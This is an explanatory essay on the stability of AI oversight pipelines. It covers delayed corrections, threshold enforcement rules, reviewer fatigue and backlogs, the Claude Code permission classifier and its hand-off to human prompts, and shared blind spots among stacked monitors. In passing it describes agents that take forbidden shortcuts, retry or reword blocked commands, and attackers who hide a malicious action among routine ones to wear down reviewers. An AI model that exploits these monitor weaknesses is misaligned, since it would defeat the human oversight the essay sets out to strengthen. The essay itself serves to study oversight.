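The small-gain theorem also applies to this equation if we treat the delayed error as an outside input, an approach that *Small gain theorems for general networks of heterogeneous infinite-dimensional systems* describes for systems with delays in general. Waiting doesn't make an error larger, so the delay has a gain of 1. The layer's gain from the delayed input is β/(1 − a), by the same sum as for the exception list, so the loop gain is below 1 if β < 1 − a. Clark's theorem, which *Global Dynamical Behaviours and Periodicity of a Certain Quadratic-Rational Difference Equation* (2021) uses, gives the same test: the equation is stable if the absolute values of its coefficients add up to less than 1.

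| a | Small-gain limit on β, any delay | Exact, δ = 1 | Exact, δ = 2 | Exact, δ = 5 | Exact, δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

At a = 0.5 and a delay of two, the small-gain test limits the correction to 0.50, although anything below 0.78 would be stable. The limit is lower because it guarantees stability at every delay. The exact limit falls towards 1 − a as the delay grows, so no higher limit could give that guarantee. The small-gain limit is the right one for a company that has no idea how old its information is.

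The last row is more of a problem because the small-gain test allows no correction as a approaches 1. The theorem treats correction as a disturbance, but the policy rule's threshold can't recover without it, so the test can't certify that rule.

There is a way round this. AlSharawi and Cánovas (2025), in *Increasing delay as a strategy to prove stability*, substitute the equation into itself before adding up the coefficients. For the threshold with α = 0.3 and a delay of two, the coefficients are 1 and −0.3, whose absolute values add up to 1.3. After three substitutions the equation becomes

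e(t+1) = 0.4 e(t−3) − 0.3 e(t−4) − 0.21 e(t−5)

and the sum is 0.91, which proves stability. AlSharawi and Cánovas show that a stable equation always passes after enough substitutions and that an unstable one never does. So the small-gain test fails here because it looks only one step ahead, much like the classical theorem in Geiselhart and Wirth's example of a drifting layer that another layer stabilizes. For several layers connected with delays, *Razumikhin-type ISS Lyapunov function and small gain theorem* (2023) proves a small-gain theorem in discrete time, together with a converse for exponentially ISS networks.

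### Counting corrections that are already under way

The company in the example ignores the changes it has made since the log was recorded. At the second revision, the log still shows an error of 0.10, but the company has already lowered the threshold by 0.03 and could subtract that from the error. If it accounts for every change it made in the last two months, it responds to the current error, so the delay no longer matters and even α = 0.8 works.

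Counting part of it helps too. If the company takes into account a share c of the corrections under way, its estimate of the error is c e(t) + (1 − c) e(t−δ), and the equation becomes

e(t+1) = (1 − αc) e(t) − α(1 − c) e(t−δ)

For α up to 1, the coefficients pass the small-gain test when c is above one half, so a company that counts more than half of its unseen corrections is stable at any delay. But it needs to know roughly how each revision changed the error. It also cannot see new disturbances for two months, however good its records are.

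People are notoriously bad at this kind of bookkeeping. In a classroom exercise called the beer game, each player runs one company in a supply chain and orders goods that arrive weeks later. When their stock runs low, players order more, and when no goods arrive, they order more again. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed the usual operational causes of swings in orders, such as uncertain demand. Orders still swung, partly because players didn't fully count the orders already on their way. The paper also cites evidence that agents built on language models make the same mistake.

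In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of language-model agents also amplified orders along the chain when demand was stable and known (p < 0.001), though their orders varied much less than human players' did. Sharing information between the companies reduced the variance for all four kinds of team.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) gave agents a similar game with a three-period delay and let them choose their own orders. Customers wanted 12 units per period, give or take 3. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, and further up the chain the ratio reached 179. A textbook ordering rule also amplified the variance, by about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier. The amplification should not all be attributed to the delay, because the agents also ordered in batches (two of the three models placed no order in 39% to 60% of their decisions)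 and there was no version of the game without a delay. With identical demand and settings, the supplier's ratio for GPT-6 Luna was 8 in one run and 134 in the next.

### Where to put the correctors

If the loop is stable, the delay doesn't affect where it settles. In Itkin's model, the remaining error depends on how hard the faulty agents push, how strong the verifier is and where the correctors are placed. A stronger verifier reduces that error but brings the loop closer to its stability limit. Adding correctors avoids this trade-off, at least as long as no agent moves too far in a single round. Each added corrector lowers the bound on the remaining error, and the slowest-fading pattern fades at least as fast as before.

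When only a limited number of agents can be correctors, Itkin proposes choosing them one at a time, always taking the agent whose correction most reduces an overall measure of error. A second corrector near the first reduces this measure by less than it would alone, and this property guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. The rule tends to pick agents that connect otherwise separate groups.

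The June version's example has three tightly linked groups of five agents. Eight correctors chosen this way cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.9 for picking the agents with the most connections and 2.5 for picking at random. The rule hardly beats chance here, probably because any eight correctors among fifteen agents cover most of the network. Itkin has not tried the rule on language models, and the September version adds that the guarantee doesn't extend to the mean squared error.

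### Experiments on delayed verification

Itkin first simulated eight agents with a verifier whose push levels off for large errors, and increased the verifier's strength until the group kept oscillating. At delays of one, two and three rounds, the formula gave limits of 16.30, 10.21 and 7.45 in the simulation's units. The oscillations began at 16.57, 10.38 and 7.57, each 1.7% above the prediction. The June version attributed the gap to the levelling-off. Because the gap is the same size at every delay, it more likely comes from the spacing of the strengths that were tried. The September version claims only that the oscillations begin near the predicted limit, at the resolution of the sweep. For small errors, the simulated verifier is almost exactly the linear one in the formula, so the simulation mainly checks the algebra.

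The second experiment used real language models. Three agents answered eight questions, each asking them to estimate a quantity with a known value. A separate program took each agent's latest estimate, subtracted half of the error from some rounds earlier (α = 0.5), and offered the result as a suggestion. The agents were prompted to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge. If they obeyed perfectly, their estimates should settle when the error is current and diverge when it is five rounds old, because the limit on α at that delay is 0.285.

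Itkin ran each model 24 times at each delay and counted the runs in which the average estimate strayed clearly to both sides of the truth. With the five-round delay, this happened in 96% to 100% of runs for five models (Mistral-7B, Phi-4, Gemma-4-12B and two versions of Qwen3), compared with 0% to 4% without a delay. For a sixth model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, it happened in 58% of runs with the delay and in none without it. The estimates stayed within bounds, whereas the equation's solution would diverge.

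These runs show less about stability than the June version suggested, because a stable loop can also overshoot. At a delay of five rounds, any correction above α = 0.067 overshoots. With α = 0.2, well inside the stable range, an initial error of 1 in the equation would swing to −0.6 before returning toward zero. The experiment does show that the models pass a late correction on instead of damping it out. As the September version notes, whether they would correct one another this way without a program telling them how is a separate question.

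That version also contains several other corrections. The June version gave the delays as one and six rounds, but they were zero and five because of an indexing error in the program. The claim that only weak, prompt corrections were stable was wrong, since a correction of 1.5 is stable without a delay. Under the original plan to analyze only runs in which the estimates moved noticeably, two of the five successful models have no usable comparison. Itkin no longer claims that matching delays in communication and verification are always the worst case, or that real agents are probably more stable than the model.

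One withdrawn argument matters for oversight. The June version held that factual answers can't oscillate because their error can't fall below zero, so a correction that overshoots simply stops at the truth. The same would then hold for a miss rate. The September version gives a counterexample. Let the error p rise by 1 in each round and fall by the previous round's error, capped at 2, without ever going below zero:

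p(t+1) = max(0, p(t) − min(2, p(t−1)) + 1)

Starting from zero, p runs through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and then repeats. Keeping p from falling below zero prevents oscillation only if nothing keeps adding new errors, and in the coding pipeline the agents continually add them.

To test factual answers properly, Itkin ran a new study in September with 400 questions, half from PsiloQA and half from TruthfulQA, which are both collections for studying false answers by language models. Three agents discussed each question for 48 rounds with four peers who always gave wrong answers. A verifier with access to evidence corrected the agents either immediately or after a five-round delay. Itkin then compared how much the share of wrong answers fluctuated in the second half of each run.

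The result did not establish whether the delay increased or decreased the fluctuation, because the agents often declined to answer and missing answers can't be scored as right or wrong. Depending on how those answers are filled in, the delay could have changed the fluctuation, measured as a standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, by anything from −0.21 to 0.21 on PsiloQA and from −0.14 to 0.13 on TruthfulQA. When only visibly wrong answers are counted, the changes were 0.003 and 0.002, with 95% intervals that included zero and stayed below 0.014. This second measure was chosen afterwards, and Itkin warns against reading it as proof of stability. Still, it would probably have shown a large destabilizing effect, at least for this model and this delay.

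### Policy rules that tighten when incidents cross a threshold

A company doesn't always correct in proportion to the error. Its policy might be to leave agents alone until last month's incidents exceed some number, and then tighten restrictions sharply. Itkin studies such policies in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), with regulators and content moderators in mind.

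Let x be the share of agents that take forbidden shortcuts. A shortcut gains an agent a, and costs it C if the rule catches it. The rule catches it with probability p, which depends on the value of x a time Δ ago:

x' = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t−Δ))]

Shortcuts spread when their gain exceeds their expected loss and decline when it is smaller. The probability p rises with the share of shortcuts x along an S-shaped curve, whose sharpness k determines how abruptly the rule switches from lenient to strict. The share stops changing at x*, where p(x*) = a/C, because the gain and the expected loss are then equal.

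To see whether the system returns to x* after a small disturbance, write x = x* + u. The bracket is zero at x*, so for small u only the change in p matters:

u' = −b u(t−Δ), with b = C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*)

This is the threshold equation in continuous time. At the edge of stability u swings steadily, say u = cos(ωt). The left side is then −ω sin(ωt) and the right side is −b cos(ωt − ωΔ). These agree if ω = b and ωΔ = π/2, when the rule is responding to the state of a quarter of a cycle earlier. The critical delay is therefore

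Δc = π/(2C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*))

*A global stability criterion for scalar functional differential equations* gives the same limit of π/2 for the product of b and the delay.

With C = 1, a = 0.5, x* = 0.5 and k = 10, the slope p′(x*) is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so b = 0.625 and the critical delay is about 2.5 units of time. Without enforcement, the odds of an agent taking shortcuts would grow by 65% per unit. If they would grow that much in a week, the company's statistics can be at most about two and a half weeks old. Doubling the sharpness k to 20 halves the critical delay to about 1.3 weeks. A gradual rule therefore remains stable with older statistics than a sudden one that aims at the same level of shortcuts.

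Itkin proves that, for this family of curves, the swings beyond the critical delay settle into a steady cycle whose size increases gradually from zero as the delay passes the limit. A company slightly over the limit would see only small swings in its incident counts, so its pipeline could still be safe even though it would be unstable.

### Which agents a delayed rule destabilizes

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities, using three kinds of population. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose to conform, act moderately or break the rules, and the chance of punishment depended on the amount of rule-breaking some steps earlier. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents followed a simple rule based on the delayed alarm level, their neighbours' behaviour and whether they had just been punished, without any longer memory. Learning agents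 used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought in each situation.

The table shows the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls runaway, at a sharpness of 10:

| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
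| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" if more than 40% of the agents broke the rules at some point in its second half. The term doesn't imply unlimited growth, and the average share of agents breaking the rules over that half never exceeded 30%. Changing the cut-off changes the exact figures but not the order of the three populations. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, the runaway rate is 100% with a cut-off of 30% and 64% with a cut-off of 50%.

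Fixed agents ignore the alarm, so there is no feedback loop to destabilize. Reactive agents are perfectly stable without a delay, and 90% of runs are stable at a delay of two steps, but runaway behavior occurs in 62% of runs at three steps. The agents all break the rules together as soon as the alarm is low, and the delayed punishment arrives only afterwards.

Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay because learning agents remember past punishments, which fits the figures for delays of four steps or more. But their memory had a drawback, since without a delay the learning agents were the least steady of the three, with only about 42% of runs stable. The sharpness of the rule mattered for them too. At a delay of 15 steps, runaway rose from 16% of runs at a sharpness of 3 to 64% at a sharpness of 40, with the biggest jump between 7 and 10.

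None of these agents is a language model, and it isn't obvious which column a coding agent belongs in. A coding agent that never learns the current threshold behaves like a fixed agent towards it, while one that reads the reason for each refusal and tries something else is reactive, at least within a session. The engineers who use the agents may matter more. If they stop splitting up risky tasks whenever the monitor has been lenient for a while, they complete the feedback loop even if the agents never change.

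In an exploratory experiment, Itkin again used learning agents but replaced the constant punishment strength with one set by a regulator that also used Q-learning. At a delay of six steps, runaway fell from 32% of runs to 20%, while milder oscillation rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs per condition, the fall in runaway could be due to chance. The regulator received the same delayed information as the rule it was adjusting, so it could respond to a swing only after the swing had begun.

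## Human reviewers whose accuracy falls with workload

Reviewers' accuracy depends on how many cases they have to review, as well as on the monitor's mistakes. The four-layer pipeline left out this effect of workload by giving reviewers a fixed gain of 0.8 from the monitor. A monitor that flags too many harmless actions can make reviewers worse at judging the dangerous ones, so a gain measured at one caseload may not hold at another.

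### When flags arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags 1%. That makes 1,000 flags a day. If the reviewers can handle 600, the backlog q follows

q(t+1) = q(t) + 1,000 − 600

and grows by 400 a day. After 20 working days, 8,000 cases are waiting, and a new case waits more than 13 days for its turn. Above capacity, the backlog accumulates like an exception list that nobody clears, so this layer is not input-to-state stable (ISS). Careful reviewers can't prevent this, and if they take longer over each case, the backlog grows faster. Recovery is also slow. If the company cuts the flags to 500 a day, the 8,000 cases take 80 working days to clear.

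Running just below capacity is risky too. If flags arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average number of unfinished cases in the simplest queueing model is λ/(μ − λ), where λ is the number of flags a day and μ the number the team can handle. With μ = 600, the average is 5 cases at 500 flags a day, 29 at 580, 59 at 590 and 599 at 599. Ten more flags a day add less than one unfinished case at 500 but 30 at 580, so the queue's gain depends on how close the team is to capacity.

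A more sensitive monitor can easily produce more flags than reviewers can handle. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. With 100,000 harmless actions a day, that is 8,500 false flags from the first stage alone, or 400 from both stages together. The second stage brings the load within the reviewers' capacity, but it also raises the miss rate on real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%.

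Agents also retry refused actions. If 30% of flagged actions lead to another attempt that the monitor also flags, 1,000 initial flags become 1,000/(1 − 0.3), or about 1,430. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that when agents share a limited service, unrestricted retries similarly add load just when capacity has fallen, so the system needs to limit how much work it admits.

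More accurate agents don't necessarily reduce the harm. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI-assisted development triples a review agency's applications, and better screening halves its errors per application. The agency still makes 50% more harmful approvals, since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that inspectors are especially prone to missing rare errors, so checking highly accurate output can take more effort per error found.

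### How a stricter rule can let more through

Reviewers with a growing backlog will probably speed up. Ten reviewers with seven hours each can spend seven minutes on a case if there are 600 a day, but only 4.2 minutes if there are 1,000. The queue then stays short, but accuracy falls. Here is an invented example:

| Flags a day | Dangerous actions the monitor flags | Share of those the reviewers catch | Dangerous actions caught overall |
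|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 600 | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 55% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 25% | 24% |

Suppose the company tightens the policy rule whenever more than 45% of dangerous actions get through, and relaxes it when fewer do. If the figures change linearly between rows, 45% get through at 350 flags a day and again at about 750.

The pipeline is stable at 350 flags a day. If the number drops, the monitor misses more dangerous actions and the company tightens the rule, and if it rises slightly, fewer get through and the company relaxes the rule. At 700 flags a day, the company would also relax the rule, and the number would drift back to 350. But at 800, more than 46% of dangerous actions get through, so the company tightens the rule. The monitor then flags more, the reviewers pay less attention to each case, more dangerous actions get through, and the next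 incident leads to a still stricter rule.

The same policy therefore gives negative feedback below 750 flags a day and positive feedback above that. A faulty model upgrade that suddenly raised flags from 350 to 800 a day would push the pipeline into positive feedback. To recover, the company would have to flag less, which is hard to defend just after an incident.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

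Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off for coding agents. The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th case, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

The cases were 125 agent actions, chosen to be difficult. Some were ambiguous, such as installing a package. Others were disguised attacks, or harmless commands that looked alarming. Turan personally labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer and the others ran automatically. Turan then varied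 the threshold to find the safest escalation rate:

| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Danger that gets through at that rate | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds. Turan stresses that this modelling result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the formula to real people. With C = 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly through the 125 cases, the formula alone predicts that 52% of those actions get through at full escalation, close to the simulated 57%.

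The best escalation rates shouldn't be used as targets for ordinary work. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous, a share close to the best escalation rates. If only one action in a thousand were dangerous, the best rate would presumably be far lower.

It is also unclear what counts as a reviewer's error on such cases. Turan had a language model label the actions in three different reviewer roles, and the labels agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role.

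Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With C = 25 and a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the policy escalates only 26%, the attack never succeeds with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 it succeeds as often as under the stricter policy.

In this model, reviewers never recover, because ℓ only goes up. Whether real reviewers recover probably depends on why their accuracy falls. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes cognitive overload, caused by too much or too complex work, from desensitization, caused by seeing the same alert repeatedly. A lighter day should relieve overload, but desensitization may last much longer.

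### Code reviewers and hospital staff

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Between the first and last tenths, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

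Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, because those whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. The agents also received updates during the period, and the study did not measure code quality, so the higher approval rates may have been justified. The longer waits suggest a backlog, but reviewers whose waits grew were not clearly more likely to approve (correlation 0.08, p ≈ 0.21).

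The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* includes 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some studies linked frequent alerts of little use to slower responses or none, and staff in some hospitals switched the alarms off.

Users of Claude Code do something similar. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users reduce their workload by removing the check, and a saved rule stays in force after they have rested. (The automatic mode, in which a classifier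 checks actions, ignores the broadest rules.)

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's test comes closer to measuring a reviewer's accuracy. It gave each of 1,053 paid testers one planted dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

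The testers' miss rate rose from about 83% when they were fresh to 95%, so workload can explain only about 12 percentage points of it. Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100% accuracy, an assumption Turan calls optimistic. Fewer prompts would help people like these testers somewhat, but most of the problem would remain.

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is small, and the 95% interval for the human block rate is 11.5% to 15.7%. The testers and the classifier also judged the same commands, so the comparison between them is fair for commands of this kind.

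It is less certain that developers would do equally badly on their own projects. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where an approval could not harm anything they owned, and this probably made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which probably made them more careful. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

The decline during sessions could also be due to differences between testers. Anthropic does not say in its account whether the position of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they would have been more likely to miss the command anyway. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study also can't show whether a break restores accuracy.

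The classifier's 89% doesn't apply to every kind of danger either. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic reported for real overstepping, largely because the classifier did not check file edits.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

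### Switching from the classifier to a person

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier in a Claude Code session now pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the user gets permission prompts again. The classifier resumes once the user approves a prompted action. The total count carries on through the session and resets only when it reaches 20 and triggers the return to prompts. Users cannot change either limit.

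The rule switches between two layers with very different accuracy. Suppose an agent keeps proposing one of the dangerous commands from the study. If the classifier gives the same verdict every time, the command has an 11% chance of passing. If the classifier blocks it three times and the user then decides with the testers' accuracy, the overall chance of passing is

0.11 + 0.89 × 0.864 ≈ 0.88

So the switch could raise the risk from 11% to 88%. The real figure is probably much lower than 88%, because a prompt after several blocks is unusual and users may read it more carefully than one in a long series. At the payroll company Gusto, only about 10% of sessions include any block, so at most about 10% reach the switch.

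The user may also know something about their systems that the classifier doesn't, which Anthropic says is the usual reason for repeated blocks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries, so three blocks in a row almost always have a common cause. Either the classifier has misunderstood the task, in which case the user should decide, or the agent keeps trying something dangerous, in which case the classifier should. The rule applies the same way in both cases. A very long session can, however, reach the limit of 20 by chance, since 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false alarms.

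Returning control to the classifier after a single approval keeps the user's workload low. If the session stayed in manual mode, the user would face a long series of prompts, the condition under which the testers did worst.

Runs without a user present have nobody to switch to. Anthropic's original design ended such a run when it reached either limit. Now the agent continues without the blocked action. This avoids losing hours of work to false alarms, but it also removes a limit on retries. If every retry had an independent 11% chance of passing, at least one of 20 retries would pass 90% of the time. Repeating the same command should succeed much less often, but rewording it might come closer to that rate.

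### Sending people fewer and better cases

An escalation budget limits how many cases reviewers receive. The company must then decide whether to delay the remaining cases, rely on the monitor's verdict alone, or prevent them by allowing the agents to do less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into agent systems, takes the third approach. Under this proposal, a flood of escalations narrows what the agent may do or brings in a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope is negative feedback, since more flags lead to less activity and so to fewer flags. Adding a second approver makes the overload worse, because if every case needs two people, 1,000 flags require 2,000 reviews from a team that can do 600.

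Choosing cases carefully may matter more than the size of the budget. In the testers' figures, a reviewer with few cases catches 17% of the dangerous ones, and a reviewer with many catches 5%. Sending reviewers a short list therefore catches more than sending them everything if the list contains more than 29% (5/17) of the dangerous actions. If a monitor's short list contains 89% of them, reviewers would catch about 15% of all dangerous actions, three times as many as with no selection. These estimates assume that workload caused the decline in the study.

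The other evidence for targeted escalation is suggestive. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of permission prompts, so they engage with some decisions, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff dismissed alerts that arrived at the wrong moment or had little to do with their job, but welcomed ones that saved them work. One participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them, which means that a low level of complaints is not evidence that review works.

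Some users already choose when to check an AI's work. In an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do this more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt more when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Fewer approvals can therefore mean that users supervise differently as well as less.

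Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much agent code. In Turan's model, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 cases would catch about 56% of dangerous actions spread over 100 cases, while four such reviewers with 25 cases each would catch all of them. Rotation can't raise real reviewers above their accuracy when fresh, which was only 17% in Anthropic's test. Moving someone from one agent's code to another's might not help, because the same reviewers became more lenient by similar amounts towards several different agents, though that comparison rests on only 75 pairs of reviewer and agent.

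Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an automated system gradually erodes the skills that supervision requires, so a lighter caseload is not enough. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which argues that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moments when it fails. This skill loss happens over months or years, so a weekend off would not reverse it. Besides breaks and rotation, they recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, record their own view before seeing the agent's, and review related actions together.

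They wrote a position paper and did not test these measures on people overseeing agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through many steps while it acts. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose when they supervise agents, or how fast.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the agents' work and recording which ones reviewers catch, which would help to answer this question. Suppose each of ten reviewers gets one planted case a day and catches 80% of them. After 20 working days, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about ±6 percentage points for the team but ±18 for one reviewer. The test can therefore show that the team is getting worse, but not that one person was tired on a particular afternoon. Mitchell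 and colleagues also warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to improve their measured catch rate.

### Whether the CASE inequality can be measured

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list oversight that saturates before people can intervene among the dangers of multi-agent systems. Telukunta and colleagues try to turn this into a test that a company can pass or fail. Their CASE framework starts from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. They express it as

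H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, a measure of how varied and unpredictable it is, H(O) is the entropy of the oversight system's responses, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once those responses are known.

As written, this inequality always holds, because the right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which is never larger than H(O). Even a reviewer who approves everything satisfies it. That reviewer's responses never vary, so H(O) is 0. They also contain no information about the agents, so H(A|O) equals H(A) and the right-hand side is 0 as well.

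Telukunta and colleagues propose a second version for practical use:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

Here V stands for variety and G for how much tools such as automated triage extend what people can handle. The inequality must hold at peak load. They call it a testable engineering condition but give no procedure for counting the variety of a reviewer or an agent. They also acknowledge in their limitations section that the entropy of agent behaviour is hard to estimate in production.

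The inequality becomes measurable if V_human is the number of cases people can review in a day, V_agents is the number of actions the agents take in a day, and G is the number of actions per case sent to a person. With these definitions, it is the same condition as for the queue. If 1% of 100,000 actions are flagged, G is 100 and the left-hand side is 600 × 100 = 60,000, so the company fails the condition. If 0.4% are flagged, G is 250 and the left-hand side is 150,000, so the company meets it.

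But a company can now pass by switching the monitor off, because if the monitor flags nothing, no cases reach the reviewers and G is infinite. The test therefore also needs a limit on how many dangerous actions get through. V_human needs a standard of accuracy too, because the testers who blocked 5% of dangerous commands still kept up with their prompts. A company could define V_human as the largest daily caseload at which reviewers catch, say, 80% of planted errors.

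Requiring this at peak load is stricter than necessary for stability. If reviewers can handle 600 flags a day, normally get 500, and one day get 1,200, they can clear the 600 left over in the next six working days. The stricter requirement makes sense if reviewers rush on the busy day, because clearing the backlog later won't undo a dangerous action they approved.

A company that passes now may fail later. Telukunta and colleagues point out that the easier it is to deploy agents, the sooner their number outgrows a fixed capacity for oversight, and they report seeing this on platforms they have run. If a company starts with 400 flags a day and that number grows by 10% a month, it will exceed a capacity of 600 a day in the fifth month.

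## Errors that several layers share

Every layer of a company's oversight can miss the same dangerous action, even when reviewers keep up with their caseload. Errors amplify around a loop only if one layer's error causes another's, but layers that don't influence each other can still make the same error if it has a common cause. If the monitor and the reviewers both learned from the same outdated manual that a command is harmless, both will let it through, even if neither sees the other's verdicts.

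The small-gain theorem treats a shared cause of error as an outside disturbance and bounds the lasting error only in proportion to the disturbance's size. In the pipeline with a loop gain of 0.75, a disturbance that added one lasting wrong exception to the monitor's list ended up adding four. If the same cause also leads the reviewers to make one more wrong ruling a week, the total is (1 + 0.5 × 1)/(1 − 0.75) = 6. The pipeline is stable in both cases. Cutting the loop would remove the amplification, but the cause would still affect both layers at once. A stable pipeline is guaranteed to recover only after the disturbance ends, and a gap in knowledge that both layers share lasts until someone fills it.

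### How a blind spot limits a stack of monitors

Suppose three monitors check every action, and the company blocks an action if any of them objects. Each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Now suppose that 5 of those 10 points are a blind spot that all three share. They miss everything in the blind spot, and each misses 5/95 of the rest, so together they miss

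0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

or just over 5%.

| Monitors | No shared blind spot | 1-point blind spot | 5-point blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.001% |

With a 5-point blind spot, the fourth monitor lowers the miss rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Shrinking the blind spot by one point would lower the rate more than adding any number of monitors.

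The calculation requires every monitor to see every action. In the coding pipeline, the reviewers see only what the monitor flags, so they can't catch what it misses, even if they share none of its blind spots.

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If the checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept it with probability

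p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1))√(p2(1 − p2))

If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5%, the probability that both err on the same case is 0.5% if their errors are independent and about 2.5% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3. This probability can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better checker. In the example with the 5-point blind spot, the correlation between any two monitors' errors is 0.47.

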